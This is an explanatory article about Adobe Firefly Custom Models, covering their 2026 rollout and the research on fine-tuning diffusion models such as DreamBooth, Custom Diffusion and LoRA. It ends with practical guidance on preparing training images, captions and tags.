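# Adobe Firefly Custom Models: training an image generator on your own pictures

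## What Adobe announced in March 2026

Firefly is the generative AI service of Adobe, the American software company that makes Photoshop and Illustrator. It consists of a web studio and Adobe's own image, video and audio models. In the service's Firefly Custom Models feature, a customer uploads a small set of pictures, and Adobe trains a version of its image generator on them, which it calls a custom model. The customer can then generate new pictures that keep the same style or show the same character.

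On 19 March 2026, Adobe opened Custom Models to individual subscribers as a public beta, a test version that any eligible customer can use. Individuals had previously needed an invitation. Businesses had been able to buy custom models since March 2024, so the announcement mostly expanded who could train one.

### Who can train a model, and for what

The beta covers people who pay for Adobe's software themselves, and some teams. *Train Firefly Custom Models (beta)*, the help page Adobe published with the launch, lists individual plans for Creative Cloud, Adobe's subscription to design and video applications, and the Pro and Pro Plus plans for teams. Goyal (2026), in *Firefly Custom Models is now available in public beta*, a notice on Adobe's user forum dated 19 March, wrote that the beta was open to "all paid individual customers".

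Some people who fit that description, including customers in Iowa, Montreal and the United Arab Emirates, replied to the forum notice that an error message had denied them access to training. The first complaint came a day after the launch and the last on 9 June. Adobe's product page makes customers' access to training "subject to availability in their local jurisdiction". Goyal, a community manager at Adobe, asked the customer in Iowa which US state they were in, which suggests that access may depend on location, but Goyal posted no explanation. There are too few forum replies to tell how many people had the same problem.

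Credits set a second limit. Adobe's plans meter AI use in generative credits, which Adobe (2023) introduced in September 2023, when Firefly became a commercial product. Training a custom model uses credits, and so does every picture made with it. Adobe doesn't charge extra for the beta itself, but credit allowances differ greatly between plans. Thacker (2026), in *Adobe releases Photoshop 27.8*, noted that a subscription to Photoshop alone came with 25 credits a month, while training one model takes 500. Customers on that plan can access the feature but have to buy more credits before they can train a model.

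Adobe tuned the beta for three purposes:

- **Illustration style.** The customer trains on drawings, and new pictures should keep the same stroke weight, fills and colours.
- **Character.** The customer trains on one figure, which should then look the same from scene to scene.
- **Photographic style.** The customer trains on photographs that share a look, such as a kind of lighting or a colour palette, and new pictures should repeat it.

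In all three cases Adobe described the models as optimised for "ideation", the early stage of a project in which a designer tries out directions. That is a more modest claim than saying they can produce finished artwork. Digital Camera World's *Adobe Firefly can now learn and replicate your own personal art style* reports a similar use by Paul Trani, an Adobe evangelist, whose job is to demonstrate the company's products. He showed the reporter a personal custom model and said he used it mainly for ideas and as a source of parts for composite pictures.

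### Why a prompt is not enough

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a new picture. Developers train it on a very large number of images paired with text about them, adjusting its internal numbers until words and visual patterns correspond. Adobe trained the first Firefly model on pictures from Adobe Stock, its own image library, plus openly licensed work and work whose copyright had expired (Adobe, 2023).

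A prompt holds much less information than a picture. The prompt "a fox in a yellow raincoat, ink and watercolour" specifies the subject and, roughly, the medium, but not how thick the ink line is, how far the colour runs past it, how long the fox's muzzle is or which yellow the coat has. The model fills in these details with what is typical of its training images. Generation also normally starts from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. If the user then asks for the fox on a bicycle, the new picture will most likely show a different fox, though still in a yellow raincoat.

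A longer prompt helps up to a point. An illustrator can specify "thin, uneven line" and "muted ochre", but much of what makes a style recognisable has no agreed name, and a character who exists only in someone's sketchbook was never in the training images. Mike Harris likewise wrote for Digital Camera World that a prompt gives good control over the subject, but that conveying the intended style is much harder.

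Other launch coverage described the problem in similar terms. eWeek's *Adobe Firefly Expands Image and Video Generation With Custom AI Models* (2026) compared prompting to a roll of the dice, and Creative Bloq's *Can Adobe's new custom Firefly models finally tame AI?* suggested that unpredictable output may be the main reason people hesitate to use image generators at all. In Creative Bloq's interview *Adobe Firefly's custom AI models "preserve the unique soul of your work"*, Deepa Subramaniam, Adobe's vice president of product marketing for creative professionals, called consistency "one of the biggest challenges in generative AI". These are opinions rather than measurements, and Subramaniam was promoting Adobe's product. But the complaint follows fairly directly from how these models work. In the newsletter The AI Economy's *Adobe Firefly Unlocks Custom Models for Public Beta*, Ken Yeung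 explained that companies design general models to make a wide range of images, without giving priority to any one creator's style.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on a small set of new examples. Adobe starts with one of its general Firefly image models, called the base model, and trains it further on 10 to 30 of the customer's images. When a prompt doesn't specify a detail, such as the line style or the shape of a character's muzzle, the output should then resemble those images more than the base model's usual output. The customer still writes a prompt, but can use it to describe the scene.

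Adobe told Digital Camera World that custom models ran on Firefly Image Model 4 when they launched in public beta, and that it planned to move them to Image Model 5. The newer model came out of beta on the day custom models launched.

### Three years from plan to public beta

When Adobe launched Firefly as a beta on 21 March 2023, with a first model for images and text effects, it announced a plan to let customers extend the training with their own material and generate content "in their own style or brand language". By the commercial release on 13 September 2023, Adobe had counted more than two billion generations and was working with large customers on ways to adapt the models to their brands.

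Those large customers got the finished feature first. On 26 March 2024, at Adobe Summit, its digital marketing conference, Adobe (2024) released custom models to enterprises as a regular product with no beta label. A company could fine-tune Firefly on 10 to 20 of its own images and share the result across its staff. Adobe pitched this as a way to keep a brand consistent, so that every campaign background, product scene and mascot looked as if it came from the same firm. On 18 March 2025, Adobe (2025) added custom models to GenStudio for Performance Marketing, an application in which marketers could generate pictures from models already trained for them.

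Subramaniam told Creative Bloq why Adobe began with enterprises. Their teams handle large volumes of content and have to move quickly without losing what makes a brand distinct, and working with them helped Adobe see what to build for individuals. Adobe may also have had a commercial reason, which Subramaniam did not mention, because a company with a brand to protect is easier to charge for such a service than a freelance illustrator.

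On 28 October 2025, at its yearly conference for creative professionals, Adobe MAX, Adobe (2025) announced the first custom models for individuals, a private beta inside the Firefly app that was due to begin the following month. In a forum post, *Join the waitlist to train your own AI models* (2025), Adobe warned that it would invite "select" Creative Cloud members on a rolling basis and that joining the waitlist did not guarantee an invitation. Some of the coverage in March 2026 dated the feature to October 2025, which is right only for individual customers.

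The public beta of 19 March 2026 removed the list. Individuals still received a narrower version than enterprises could buy, and it worked only in the Firefly web app and Firefly Boards, a shared canvas for collecting and trying out ideas.

### The rest of the announcement

Besides custom models, the announcement presented Firefly as a single place to use more than 30 AI models, including many from other companies, which Adobe calls partner models. In March these included Google's Nano Banana 2 for images and Veo 3.1 for video, Runway's Gen-4.5 and the newly added Kling 2.5 Turbo. A user can generate a picture with one model, refine it with another and compare the results. The custom models in the beta, however, are all versions of Adobe's own Firefly models.

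The arrangement reflects a change of direction at Adobe. *Firefly has evolved* (Moltenbrey, 2026) divides Firefly's history into three phases: in-house models in 2023, a growing choice of partner models in 2024 and 2025, and from 2026 a focus on whole workflows centred on an AI agent. Subscribers can use the same Google or OpenAI models elsewhere, but a model trained on their own drawings is one of the few things in the list that another service does not automatically have. Adobe did not make this argument in the announcement, but it helps explain why custom models came first.

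The remaining items need less space:

- Firefly Image Model 5 became generally available. Adobe had put it into public beta in October 2025 as its most advanced model for generating and editing images, with a native resolution of four megapixels.
- Quick Cut turns raw video footage into a structured first edit. It was not quite new, since The Decoder's *Adobe Firefly now bundles 30+ AI models* dates its introduction to February 2026.
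- Adobe expanded its image editing tools for adding and removing objects and for extending a scene beyond its edges.
- More people could join the private beta of Project Moonlight, a conversational assistant that works across Adobe's applications and later became the Firefly AI Assistant.

### Where the feature stands in December 2026

Custom models are still in beta for individuals and teams, according to two Adobe pages, *Custom models overview* (September 2026) and *Generate and edit images with custom models* (7 October). For enterprises, they remain a regular product.

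Custom models now work in more places than they did at launch. On 18 June 2026 Adobe released Photoshop 27.8, in which users can pick a custom model in Generate Image, the command that makes a whole picture from a prompt. *Photoshop version 27.8 is live* (Bali, 2026), Adobe's notice of the update, presented this as part of a wider choice of models, alongside Google's Gemini and Black Forest Labs' Flux.2 Pro. By October custom models were available in Firefly, Photoshop, Illustrator, GenStudio, the simpler design app Adobe Express, and Firefly Services, which lets companies call Adobe's models from their own software.

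At launch, customers could use a custom model only to generate new pictures. Adobe has since added editing, so a user can open an existing image and, for example, ask for another tree in the trained style. Editing works only with a newer generation of models that Adobe labels Custom Model 5, so models from the first weeks of the beta do not appear in the editing menu.

Individuals have also gained a fourth purpose, iconography, for extending a set of icons. Five more remain for enterprises only:

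| Purpose | Individual plans | Enterprise plans |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Yes | Yes |
| Character | Yes | Yes |
| Photography | Yes | Yes |
| Iconography | Yes | Yes |
| Lifestyle photography (scenes with people) | No | Yes |
| Photoshoot of a real person | No | Yes |
| Isometric and 3D graphics | No | Yes |
| New expressions of a brand | No | Yes |
| Backgrounds for product shots | No | Yes |

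Two of the five concern photographs of people, so an individual can train a model on an invented character but has no option designed to reproduce a real person's likeness in photographs.

Adobe has developed the rest of Firefly faster than Custom Models. At MAX on 10 November 2026, Adobe (2026) added a design editor, a tool for building repeatable workflows, and new partner models, including Kling 4.0 and Nano Banana 2.1, which succeed two models it advertised in March. For companies that want deeper customisation, Adobe has a separate service, Firefly Foundry, which film studios and other owners of intellectual property use to train models on their own catalogues.

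## How a few images can change an image generator

Adobe has published little about how it trains custom models. The most detailed account is a March 2025 security fact sheet for business customers. In it, Adobe (2025) described a training service that takes at least ten of the customer's images and produces "delta weights". Weights are the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training, and delta is the usual mathematical word for a difference. When someone generates a picture, Firefly combines the delta weights with the base model, so a custom model is the base model plus a stored set of changes, not a second, complete image generator.

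Adobe's product-specific licence terms for enterprises, the *PSLT* (2026), are consistent with this. Under these terms, a custom model is compatible only with specific Firefly models. Adobe cannot give the customer a copy because the custom model works only with Adobe's models and "cannot be separated" from them.

Neither document names a training algorithm, and several methods produce something that fits the term "delta weights". Ersin Yumer, a senior director of engineering at Adobe, was more specific in a 2025 talk at Amazon's cloud computing conference. He said that customers would bring in "maybe twenty to thirty images" and fine-tune "with LoRA on top of our base model", according to an automatically generated transcript that Kazuya posted in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) stores changes to a model in very compact form.

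This is good evidence, but it is a single remark in a machine-generated transcript. Yumer gave the talk before the public beta opened and did not explain which parts of the model Adobe changes. The models in the 2026 beta probably use LoRA too, but Adobe has not confirmed it.

Yumer contrasted custom models with Firefly Foundry, for which Adobe returns to an earlier stage of the base model's training and adds the customer's material, which can amount to petabytes. Training a custom model changes the base model much less. Adobe describes custom models as a self-serve way to fine-tune on images of a single concept.

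The explanation below also assumes that Firefly's image models are diffusion models, like those in most published research on customisation. This is an inference, because Yumer mentioned diffusion layers only when describing Adobe's video models.

### How a diffusion model trains

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Developers train it by doing the opposite. They add noise to real pictures and have the network work out what they added. One training step goes as follows:

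1. Take an image, x₀, and its caption, c.
2. Pick a random noise level, t, usually from 1 to 1,000. A higher t means more noise.
3. Draw random noise, ε, with one random number for every number in the image, and mix the two to get a noisy image, xₜ.
4. Give the network the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, and let it predict the noise.
5. Compare the prediction with the real noise, and adjust the network's weights slightly so that the error shrinks.

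The formula for the mixture in step 3 is:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here αₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers fix in advance for each noise level. It is close to 1 when t is small, so most of the image remains, and close to 0 when t is large.

Suppose αₜ is 0.81, a pixel has the value 0.5, and the noise for that pixel is −1.2. The noisy pixel is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.436 × (−1.2), or about −0.07. If the network predicts noise of −1.0, it is off by 0.2, and the squared error is 0.04.

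Training tries to make this squared error small on average, over all pixels and many examples. Malca, Samuel and Chechik (2025), in *Per-Query Visual Concept Learning*, note that most customisation methods keep the same objective, which is:

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²

θ stands for all the weights that training may change, and ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) is the network's prediction. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences between the real noise and the prediction. E means the average over images, captions, noise levels and random draws of noise. L is the loss, the number that training reduces.

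The caption matters most at high noise levels. When little noise covers a picture of a fox, the network can infer the rest from what remains visible, but when noise covers almost everything, the word "fox" is the best clue to what lies underneath. Because the network has learned to use such clues, it can later generate a picture from pure noise and a prompt.

Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of the experiments below, applies the procedure to compressed images. An encoder compresses each picture before training, and a decoder turns the finished result back into pixels. The formulas stay the same, but x₀ is the compressed picture.

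### What changes with 10 to 30 images

Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on the customer's images. Suppose an illustrator uploads 20 drawings with the same uneven ink line, and the captions describe the scenes but not the line. At first, the base model predicts the noise around each line slightly wrongly, because its predictions fit more typical lines. The same error occurs in every drawing, whatever the caption, so training reduces it by shifting what the model draws by default.

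But with so few images, the model can also reduce the error by memorising them. Researchers call this overfitting. The model reproduces particular features of the examples instead of what they have in common. In *Personalized Residuals for Concept-Driven Text-to-Image Generation*, Ham, Fisher and colleagues (2024) trained for 150 steps with four images per step, or 600 images in total, counting repeats. With ten training images, the model would see each one 60 times on that schedule.

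The loss doesn't separate the subject from the background because, as Malca and colleagues point out, it counts every pixel equally. If a character stands in the same kitchen in every training image, reproducing the kitchen lowers the error as much as reproducing the character does, and the kitchen may turn up in later pictures meant to show the character on a beach.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could already do. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures of moongates, which are circular openings in garden walls. Afterward, the prompt "photo of a moon" produced images that looked like moongates. Similarly, training on one toy tortoise could make every plush toy look like that tortoise. Researchers call this forgetting, or language drift, because ordinary words lose their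 earlier meaning.

The usual remedy is to mix other pictures into the training. Kumari and colleagues added 200 real images with captions similar to those of the new concept. They then compared generated images with real ones from related categories, using a statistical distance called KID (lower is better). The distance was about 21 with the extra images and 33 without them.

### How researchers measure success

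A good custom model has to reproduce the subject or style and follow the prompt. Researchers usually estimate both with networks that turn a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar vectors. They compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Three measures are standard:

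- **CLIP image similarity (CLIP-I)** compares generated pictures with the real ones, using a network called CLIP. Its developers trained CLIP on images and their captions.
- **DINO image similarity (DINO-I)** makes the same comparison with DINO, a network that learned from images without captions. It tends to separate two individual dogs better, since captions often call both just "dog".
- **CLIP text similarity (CLIP-T)** compares the generated picture with the prompt. CLIP can do this because it produces vectors for text as well.

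A model that produces a closer likeness usually follows the prompt less well. A model that always returned one of its training images would score very well on likeness but ignore the prompt. The base model follows the prompt well but has no information about the customer's character. In Ham and colleagues' tests, every customisation method scored higher than plain Stable Diffusion on likeness and lower on CLIP text similarity.

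The scores are only comparable within one study. Malca and colleagues report text similarities of around 0.3, while Ham and colleagues report around 0.7, although both use CLIP. The measures are also imperfect substitutes for people's judgement, so several studies also use human raters.

### Textual Inversion and DreamBooth

The main question in this research has been how much of the model to change. Textual Inversion, from 2022, changes none of it. A text-to-image model turns each word of a prompt into a vector. Textual Inversion adds an invented word to the vocabulary and uses the training loss to find the vector with which the frozen model best reconstructs the user's images. In the version of Stable Diffusion that Ham and colleagues used, this meant training just 768 numbers.

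Because the model stays the same, it can still draw everything it could before. But one vector can only point to something the model can already draw, and it can hold only limited detail. NVIDIA, the chip maker, warns that a method this small may not combine several concepts well or follow a prompt closely. Kumari and colleagues' experiment, in which raters compared Textual Inversion with the team's newer method, supports the warning about prompts. The raters preferred the newer method for matching the prompt in 73% of cases, but split almost evenly on likeness.

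DreamBooth, also from 2022, instead adjusts every weight in the diffusion network. It captions the user's pictures with a phrase such as "a photo of a zwx dog". Here "zwx" is a rare identifier, a string of letters that rarely occurs in captions and so has few earlier associations to overwrite. The category word, "dog", connects the subject to what the model already contains about dogs. When Ham and colleagues left the category out of their own captions, DINO similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

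Adobe's subject models also give the trained character a unique name, called the concept ID. This name probably plays a similar role, but many methods use one, so we can't tell from it which method Adobe chose.

DreamBooth protects the ordinary meaning of "dog" with a prior-preservation loss. Before training, the original model generates a set of ordinary dogs. Training then uses these pictures alongside the user's own:

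L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² + λ · E ‖ε′ − ε_θ(x′ₜ, t, c′)‖²

The first term is the loss from above, computed on the user's images. The second is the same loss computed on the generated dog pictures, where x′ₜ is a noisy version of one of them, ε′ is its noise and c′ is a plain caption such as "a photo of a dog". The number λ sets how much the second term counts. If training changes the weights so that every dog starts to resemble the user's, the second term grows, and reducing it counteracts that change.

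The drawback of DreamBooth is that its models are large. It trains 983 million weights in Stable Diffusion, and Kumari and colleagues needed about 3 gigabytes to store each resulting model, so a service with 100,000 of them would need about 300 terabytes. Training each model took them about an hour on four A100s, NVIDIA chips for data centres.

### Custom Diffusion

Kumari and colleagues looked for a smaller part of the model that would be enough to retrain. Their method, Custom Diffusion, appeared a few months before the first Firefly beta. Two of the five authors, Richard Zhang and Eli Shechtman, worked at Adobe Research. Nupur Kumari did part of the work as an Adobe intern, and Adobe funded some of it.

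"Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion" first fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion and measured how much each layer's weights changed relative to their original size. The cross-attention layers, where the text influences the picture, changed by far the most, although they hold only 5% of the weights.

In these layers, the model calculates three things. Each part of the image gets a query, Q, and each word gets a key, K, and a value, V. If f stands for the image features and c for the text features, then:

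Q = W_q f,  K = W_k c,  V = W_v c

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The W's are matrices (tables) of weights, and d is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ measures how well each part of the image matches each word, and softmax turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. The result is a mixture of the values in those proportions. Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture a word has an effect, and the values determine what it adds there.

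Since the text enters only through W_k and W_v, Custom Diffusion trains just those two matrices in each cross-attention layer, along with a vector for the new word. These matrices make up about 3% of the model's weights. Custom Diffusion also resizes the training images at random and adds matching phrases such as "far away" or "close up" to the captions, which improved the results.

Custom Diffusion needed only four training images for some concepts. Its tests covered ten concepts, including pets, objects and scenes, with 1,000 images generated for each. It scored 0.795 on CLIP text similarity, against 0.781 for DreamBooth, and 0.775 on CLIP image similarity, against DreamBooth's 0.776. Raters slightly preferred Custom Diffusion, choosing it in 54% of comparisons for matching the prompt and 57% for likeness. Training took about 6 minutes on two A100s, and each concept took up 75 megabytes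 of storage instead of 3 gigabytes.

So training a small part of the model worked about as well as training all of it, but the scores cover objects, animals and places, not styles. For styles, the authors showed sample pictures from two models they had trained on 13 and 15 images by two artists. Both numbers fall within the 10 to 30 images that Adobe now asks for.

### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA reduces the size further in a different way. Researchers first developed it in 2021 for large language models, and others then applied it to image generators. It leaves the original weight matrix, W, untouched and learns a correction to add to it:

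W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, so the two can be added. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than m or n.

Storing B and A instead of their product saves space. Adobe has not published the dimensions of Firefly's models, so the figures here are illustrative. A 3,072 by 3,072 matrix has 9,437,184 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 3,072 × 16 weights each, or 98,304 together, about 1% of the full matrix. At two bytes per weight, the correction takes up about 0.2 megabytes instead of 19.

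In exchange, LoRA restricts which corrections are possible. At rank 1, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row, so the correction can add only one pattern to the matrix, scaled differently in each row. At rank 16, it can combine 16 such patterns. The method works because a single style or character appears to need only a modest number of them. The restriction also reduces the capacity for memorising images, though it doesn't prevent memorisation.

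This fits what Adobe has disclosed, since the product BA is a set of differences from the base model, which is what "delta weights" describes. BA is useless without the particular W it was trained to adjust. The same numbers would change the output unpredictably if added to a different base model's weights. The differences that DreamBooth or Custom Diffusion produce also depend on their base model, so Yumer's remark remains the only direct evidence that Adobe uses LoRA. LoRA's small size is an obvious reason to choose it for a company that has to keep a separate model for each of many customers.

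### Personalized Residuals

Adobe's researchers have also published a version of LoRA for image generators, called Personalized Residuals. Five of its seven authors worked at Adobe Research, and the lead author, Cusuh Ham, did the work during an internship there. Ham and colleagues presented it in June 2024 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

They applied the low-rank correction to a different part of the network from Custom Diffusion. Each block that contains a cross-attention layer ends in an output layer, and they trained corrections for these output layers only. They reasoned that such layers work on small areas of the picture and so capture finer detail. The corrections had a rank of 5% of the layer's width and totaled 1.2 million weights, about 0.1% of the number in Stable Diffusion.

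Training used a few reference images per concept and took about 3 minutes on one A100 GPU. It needed no extra pictures to keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned, because the original weights stay intact and the user can switch the correction off. Adding these extra pictures made the likeness considerably worse.

Ham and colleagues tested the method on 101 concepts, with 20 prompts for each and 50 images per prompt:

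| Method | Weights trained | CLIP text | CLIP image | DINO image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, no fine-tuning | 0 | 0.813 | 0.621 | 0.292 |
| Textual Inversion | 768 | 0.615 | 0.726 | 0.470 |
| DreamBooth | 983 million | 0.754 | 0.742 | 0.521 |
| Custom Diffusion | 19 million | 0.766 | 0.707 | 0.467 |
| Personalized Residuals | 1.2 million | 0.719 | 0.759 | 0.567 |

Personalized Residuals had the best likeness on both measures, but followed the prompt less well than DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion. Human raters preferred it to Custom Diffusion for likeness in 63% of comparisons, and split evenly between the two on following the prompt, despite the gap in CLIP text similarity. Against DreamBooth, raters preferred it in only 41% of comparisons for following the prompt. The split on likeness was 51% to 49%, well within the statistical error, so the paper's claim that it beats every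 rival on likeness is too strong. Still, it came close to DreamBooth with about one eight-hundredth of the trained weights.

The same team also varied the rank and found a trade-off between likeness to the examples and obedience to the prompt. Raising the rank from 1 to 128 increased DINO similarity, which measures likeness, from 0.415 to 0.605, but reduced text similarity, which measures obedience, from 0.740 to 0.654. Each increase in between also raised likeness and lowered obedience. However, when the team set the rank as a percentage of the layer's width, halving it lowered text similarity instead of raising it. In general, a larger correction reproduces the examples better but makes the images follow the prompt less closely. Adobe has to choose a setting like this for Firefly, and has not published it.

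Ham and colleagues also tried to avoid the trade-off by applying the correction to only part of the picture. During generation, the cross-attention layers show roughly where the subject is, so the model can use the corrected weights there and the original ones everywhere else. This helped with prompts for a new background or additional objects. It did worse with prompts for a change to the subject itself, such as a different colour, and it would make little sense for a style that should cover the whole picture.

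### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has kept the basic approach and worked on its weaknesses. One weakness is that custom subjects in the same picture can mix, so a dog may acquire features of the cat next to it. In *ConceptSplit*, Lim, Won and colleagues (2025) traced part of this problem to the keys in cross-attention. Training LoRA corrections for the keys made the model worse at assigning each word to its own area of the picture, so they trained only the values and added a step at generation time that pushes the areas for different subjects apart.

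The researchers used an object detector to check whether all the subjects appeared. With two custom subjects and no specified background, both appeared in 90% of ConceptSplit's pictures, compared with 62% for DreamBooth and under 1% for Custom Diffusion. Training the values alone reached only 55%, so much of the gain came from the step at generation time. With three subjects, the complete method succeeded in 34% of cases. It had little advantage for a single subject. Custom Diffusion, which does change the keys, came within 0.01 of its DINO score and was ahead on CLIP image similarity. The problem therefore mostly affects scenes with several trained characters.

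Lim and colleagues also measured the size and training time of each method for one concept, on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers:

| Method | What training changes | Stored size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | One word vector | 4.2 KB | about 2 hours |
| DreamBooth | The whole diffusion network | 5.2 GB | about 7 minutes |
| Custom Diffusion | Keys, values and one word vector | 97.5 MB | about 12 minutes |
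| ConceptSplit | LoRA on the values | 7.4 MB | about 3 minutes |

DreamBooth took 7 minutes in Lim and colleagues' comparison and about an hour in Kumari and colleagues', even though the latter used much more powerful hardware. The difference probably comes from the settings, since Lim and colleagues used one image per training step and Kumari and colleagues used eight. Published training times are therefore only a rough guide. File sizes depend mainly on what each method stores, and LoRA's files are consistently smaller than DreamBooth's.

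Malca and colleagues addressed the trade-off between resembling the subject and following the prompt. Their method takes a fine-tuned model and adjusts it again for a specific prompt and starting noise. It compares a generated image with a reference image at matching points, using internal features of the network that reflect the subject's appearance and its connection to the prompt. The comparison therefore concentrates on the subject instead of weighting all pixels equally.

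A single adjustment, which took about 4 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, improved both sides of the trade-off. With DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DINO similarity rose from 0.659 to 0.710 and text similarity from 0.296 to 0.358. Using the new comparisons throughout the original training did not produce this gain. The trade-off is therefore not fixed, but the adjustment requires extra computing for every prompt, which would add up in a service with as many users as Firefly. Adobe has not announced anything like this for custom models.

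The underlying models have changed too. The studies from 2022 and 2024 used versions of Stable Diffusion built on a U-Net, an older type of network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. Newer generators such as Black Forest Labs' Flux use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Malca and colleagues found that LoRA and their extra step each worked on both types of network.

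By March 2026, LoRA had become the standard choice for customising image generators. According to Shenaj, Errica and Carta (2026), the online libraries Civitai and Hugging Face host thousands of customised image models, most of them made with LoRA. Overfitting remains a problem. AIRI, an AI research institute, notes that when LoRA learns from a single image, the subject often reappears in the same pose and against the same background, regardless of the prompt. Adobe's minimum of ten images makes this less likely, provided that the images differ in everything except what the customer wants to keep.

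## Preparing the images and training the model

Researchers who customise image generators can set the rank of the correction, the number of training steps and many other settings. The steps in Adobe's October 2026 instructions, *Create and train custom models*, include no such settings. The user chooses the images, checks the text that Firefly generates about them and starts the training, so the result depends mostly on how well the user prepares the images and text.

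Suppose an illustrator has spent years drawing a fox in a yellow raincoat, always in ink and watercolour, and now wants to use Firefly to generate the same fox in new scenes.

### Choosing a use case

The illustrator opens Custom Models from the Firefly home page, selects "Create custom model" and picks a use case. Each use case is for either a subject model or a style model. Adobe recommends a subject model for repeating one particular thing, such as a character or product, and a style model for repeating a look, such as a drawing technique, palette or kind of lighting.

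Individuals can choose illustration, character, iconography or photography as their use case. Only character produces a subject model, so individuals have no option designed for products or other objects. Five more use cases, including lifestyle photography and a photoshoot of a real person, are only for enterprises. Enterprises can also define their own use case and enter the exact codes of their brand colours before training.

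The photography option for individual users isn't meant for pictures of people either. Adobe's *Best practices for training custom models*, updated in September 2026, recommends non-human subjects and advises against full-body pictures and pictures with prominent faces, hands or feet. A food photographer can use the option to repeat a kind of lighting, but it is of little use to a portrait photographer. Adobe doesn't say whether Firefly rejects the pictures it advises against.

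A character model is the better choice for the illustrator, because an illustration model would repeat the ink line and the watercolour but not necessarily the fox. Adobe recommends a separate model for each character and each style, so an illustrator with three characters would need three models.

### Choosing the images

Adobe has changed some of the technical requirements since the launch in March:

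| Requirement | Individuals, March 2026 | Individuals, late 2026 | Enterprises, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 30 |
| Format | JPG or PNG | JPG or PNG | JPG or PNG |
| Resolution | At least 1,000 pixels | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels or more | 1,024 × 1,024 or more; 2,048 for best quality |
| Shape | 16:9 at most | 16:9 at most, or 9:16 if upright | 16:9 at most, or 9:16 if upright |
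| File size | No published limit | Under 20 MB | Under 50 MB |

The August 2026 version of Adobe's *How to train Firefly Custom Models* recommends 2,048 pixels for enterprise users. Adobe's product page still gives the old minimum of 1,000 pixels, so 1,024 is safer. Small pictures also contain less of the fine detail the model is supposed to learn, such as the edge of an ink line.

All the images should have the same proportions. An enterprise version of Adobe's *Best practices for training custom models* from April 2026 explains that a model trained on upright pictures has problems with parts of the picture being cut off when it generates square ones. The illustrator should therefore crop the drawings to the shape that the finished pictures will need.

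A custom model tends to reproduce whatever its training images have in common, so the user should choose images that share only what the model should repeat and differ in everything else.

The drawings should all use the same technique because a mixed set gives the model no single look to learn. If half are watercolours and half are pencil sketches, the results may switch between the two or blend them. Poses, angles, expressions and framing should vary because the model needs examples of each. Twenty drawings of the fox from the front don't show its back, and they also make the front view a feature that all the examples share.

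A repeated prop causes trouble for the same reason. In its 2024 advice on subject models, Adobe warned that the model memorises any large item in the pictures and reproduces it much as it looked in training. The April 2026 guidance adds the examples of a hat that the character happens to wear and a white background behind every picture. Repetition is fine if it is intentional. If the fox should always wear its raincoat, every drawing can show it.

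Adobe advised in 2024 that the subject should be near the centre and fill at least a quarter of the picture. In its 2026 guidance, it advises users to crop out what they don't need and leave out pictures in which a figure is far away with a small face. Since the usual training objective counts every pixel equally, a model trained on pictures of a tiny fox in a large landscape would mostly learn about the landscape.

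In 2024 Adobe accepted images with transparent backgrounds as part of a mixed set, but it now tells users to avoid them. It has not given a reason. It may be that software has to fill the transparent area, usually with a flat colour, which would then be the same in every picture.

Some subjects are a poor fit, however good the pictures are. Adobe's enterprise guidance advises against product shots with logos or packaging, and against characters and illustrations that depend on exact colours or proportions. A custom model can produce a convincing likeness, but a manufacturer that needs its kettle reproduced exactly should use a different method. In April, Adobe also discouraged minimalist illustrations and icons. The September guidance omits that warning, but Adobe has not said whether the models have become better at them.

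### Captions, tags and the Concept ID

After the upload, Firefly analyses the images and generates a caption for each one, a set of model tags, and a name, description and sample prompt for the model. The user can edit all of these. The name, description and sample prompt only help people find and use the model. Adobe stated in March that these three fields play no part in training, so the illustrator can spend the time on the captions and tags.

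**Captions** describe what is in each picture, including the things that change from one picture to the next. They help the model separate the fox from everything else in the picture. If a caption mentions a yellow raincoat, training can connect the coat with the word "raincoat", which already has a meaning in the base model. The model is more likely to learn the coat as part of the fox if no caption mentions it. Adobe gave the same reason in its 2024 advice to describe objects other than the subject.

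Automatic captions can be wrong or vague, and an uncorrected mistake teaches the model to connect a word with the wrong thing. Adobe recommends concrete descriptions in the language the user will later use in prompts. It also warns that the Firefly base model does not recognize famous people or places, so a caption should describe a landmark as well as name it. An enterprise can use its trademarks in captions and later in prompts, but should keep them out of the tags.

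The captions should also vary in structure. Adobe's developer tutorial *Firefly Custom Models API* explains that a phrase repeated in every caption carries more weight than other phrases. If every caption for a style model contains "The background is solid black", the model depends on that sentence, and a prompt without it will not give the desired result.

**Model tags** list the traits that should stay the same in every generated picture. Adobe asks for at least three, and its examples include brown hair, soft lighting and watercolour texture. Clothing, expressions and held objects belong in the captions, because the user will want to change them. A tag such as "holding a lantern" would mark the lantern as a permanent part of the character.

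Adobe has not explained what Firefly does with the tags. It may automatically add them to every caption and prompt. This is a guess, but it would explain why Adobe wants only permanent traits as tags.

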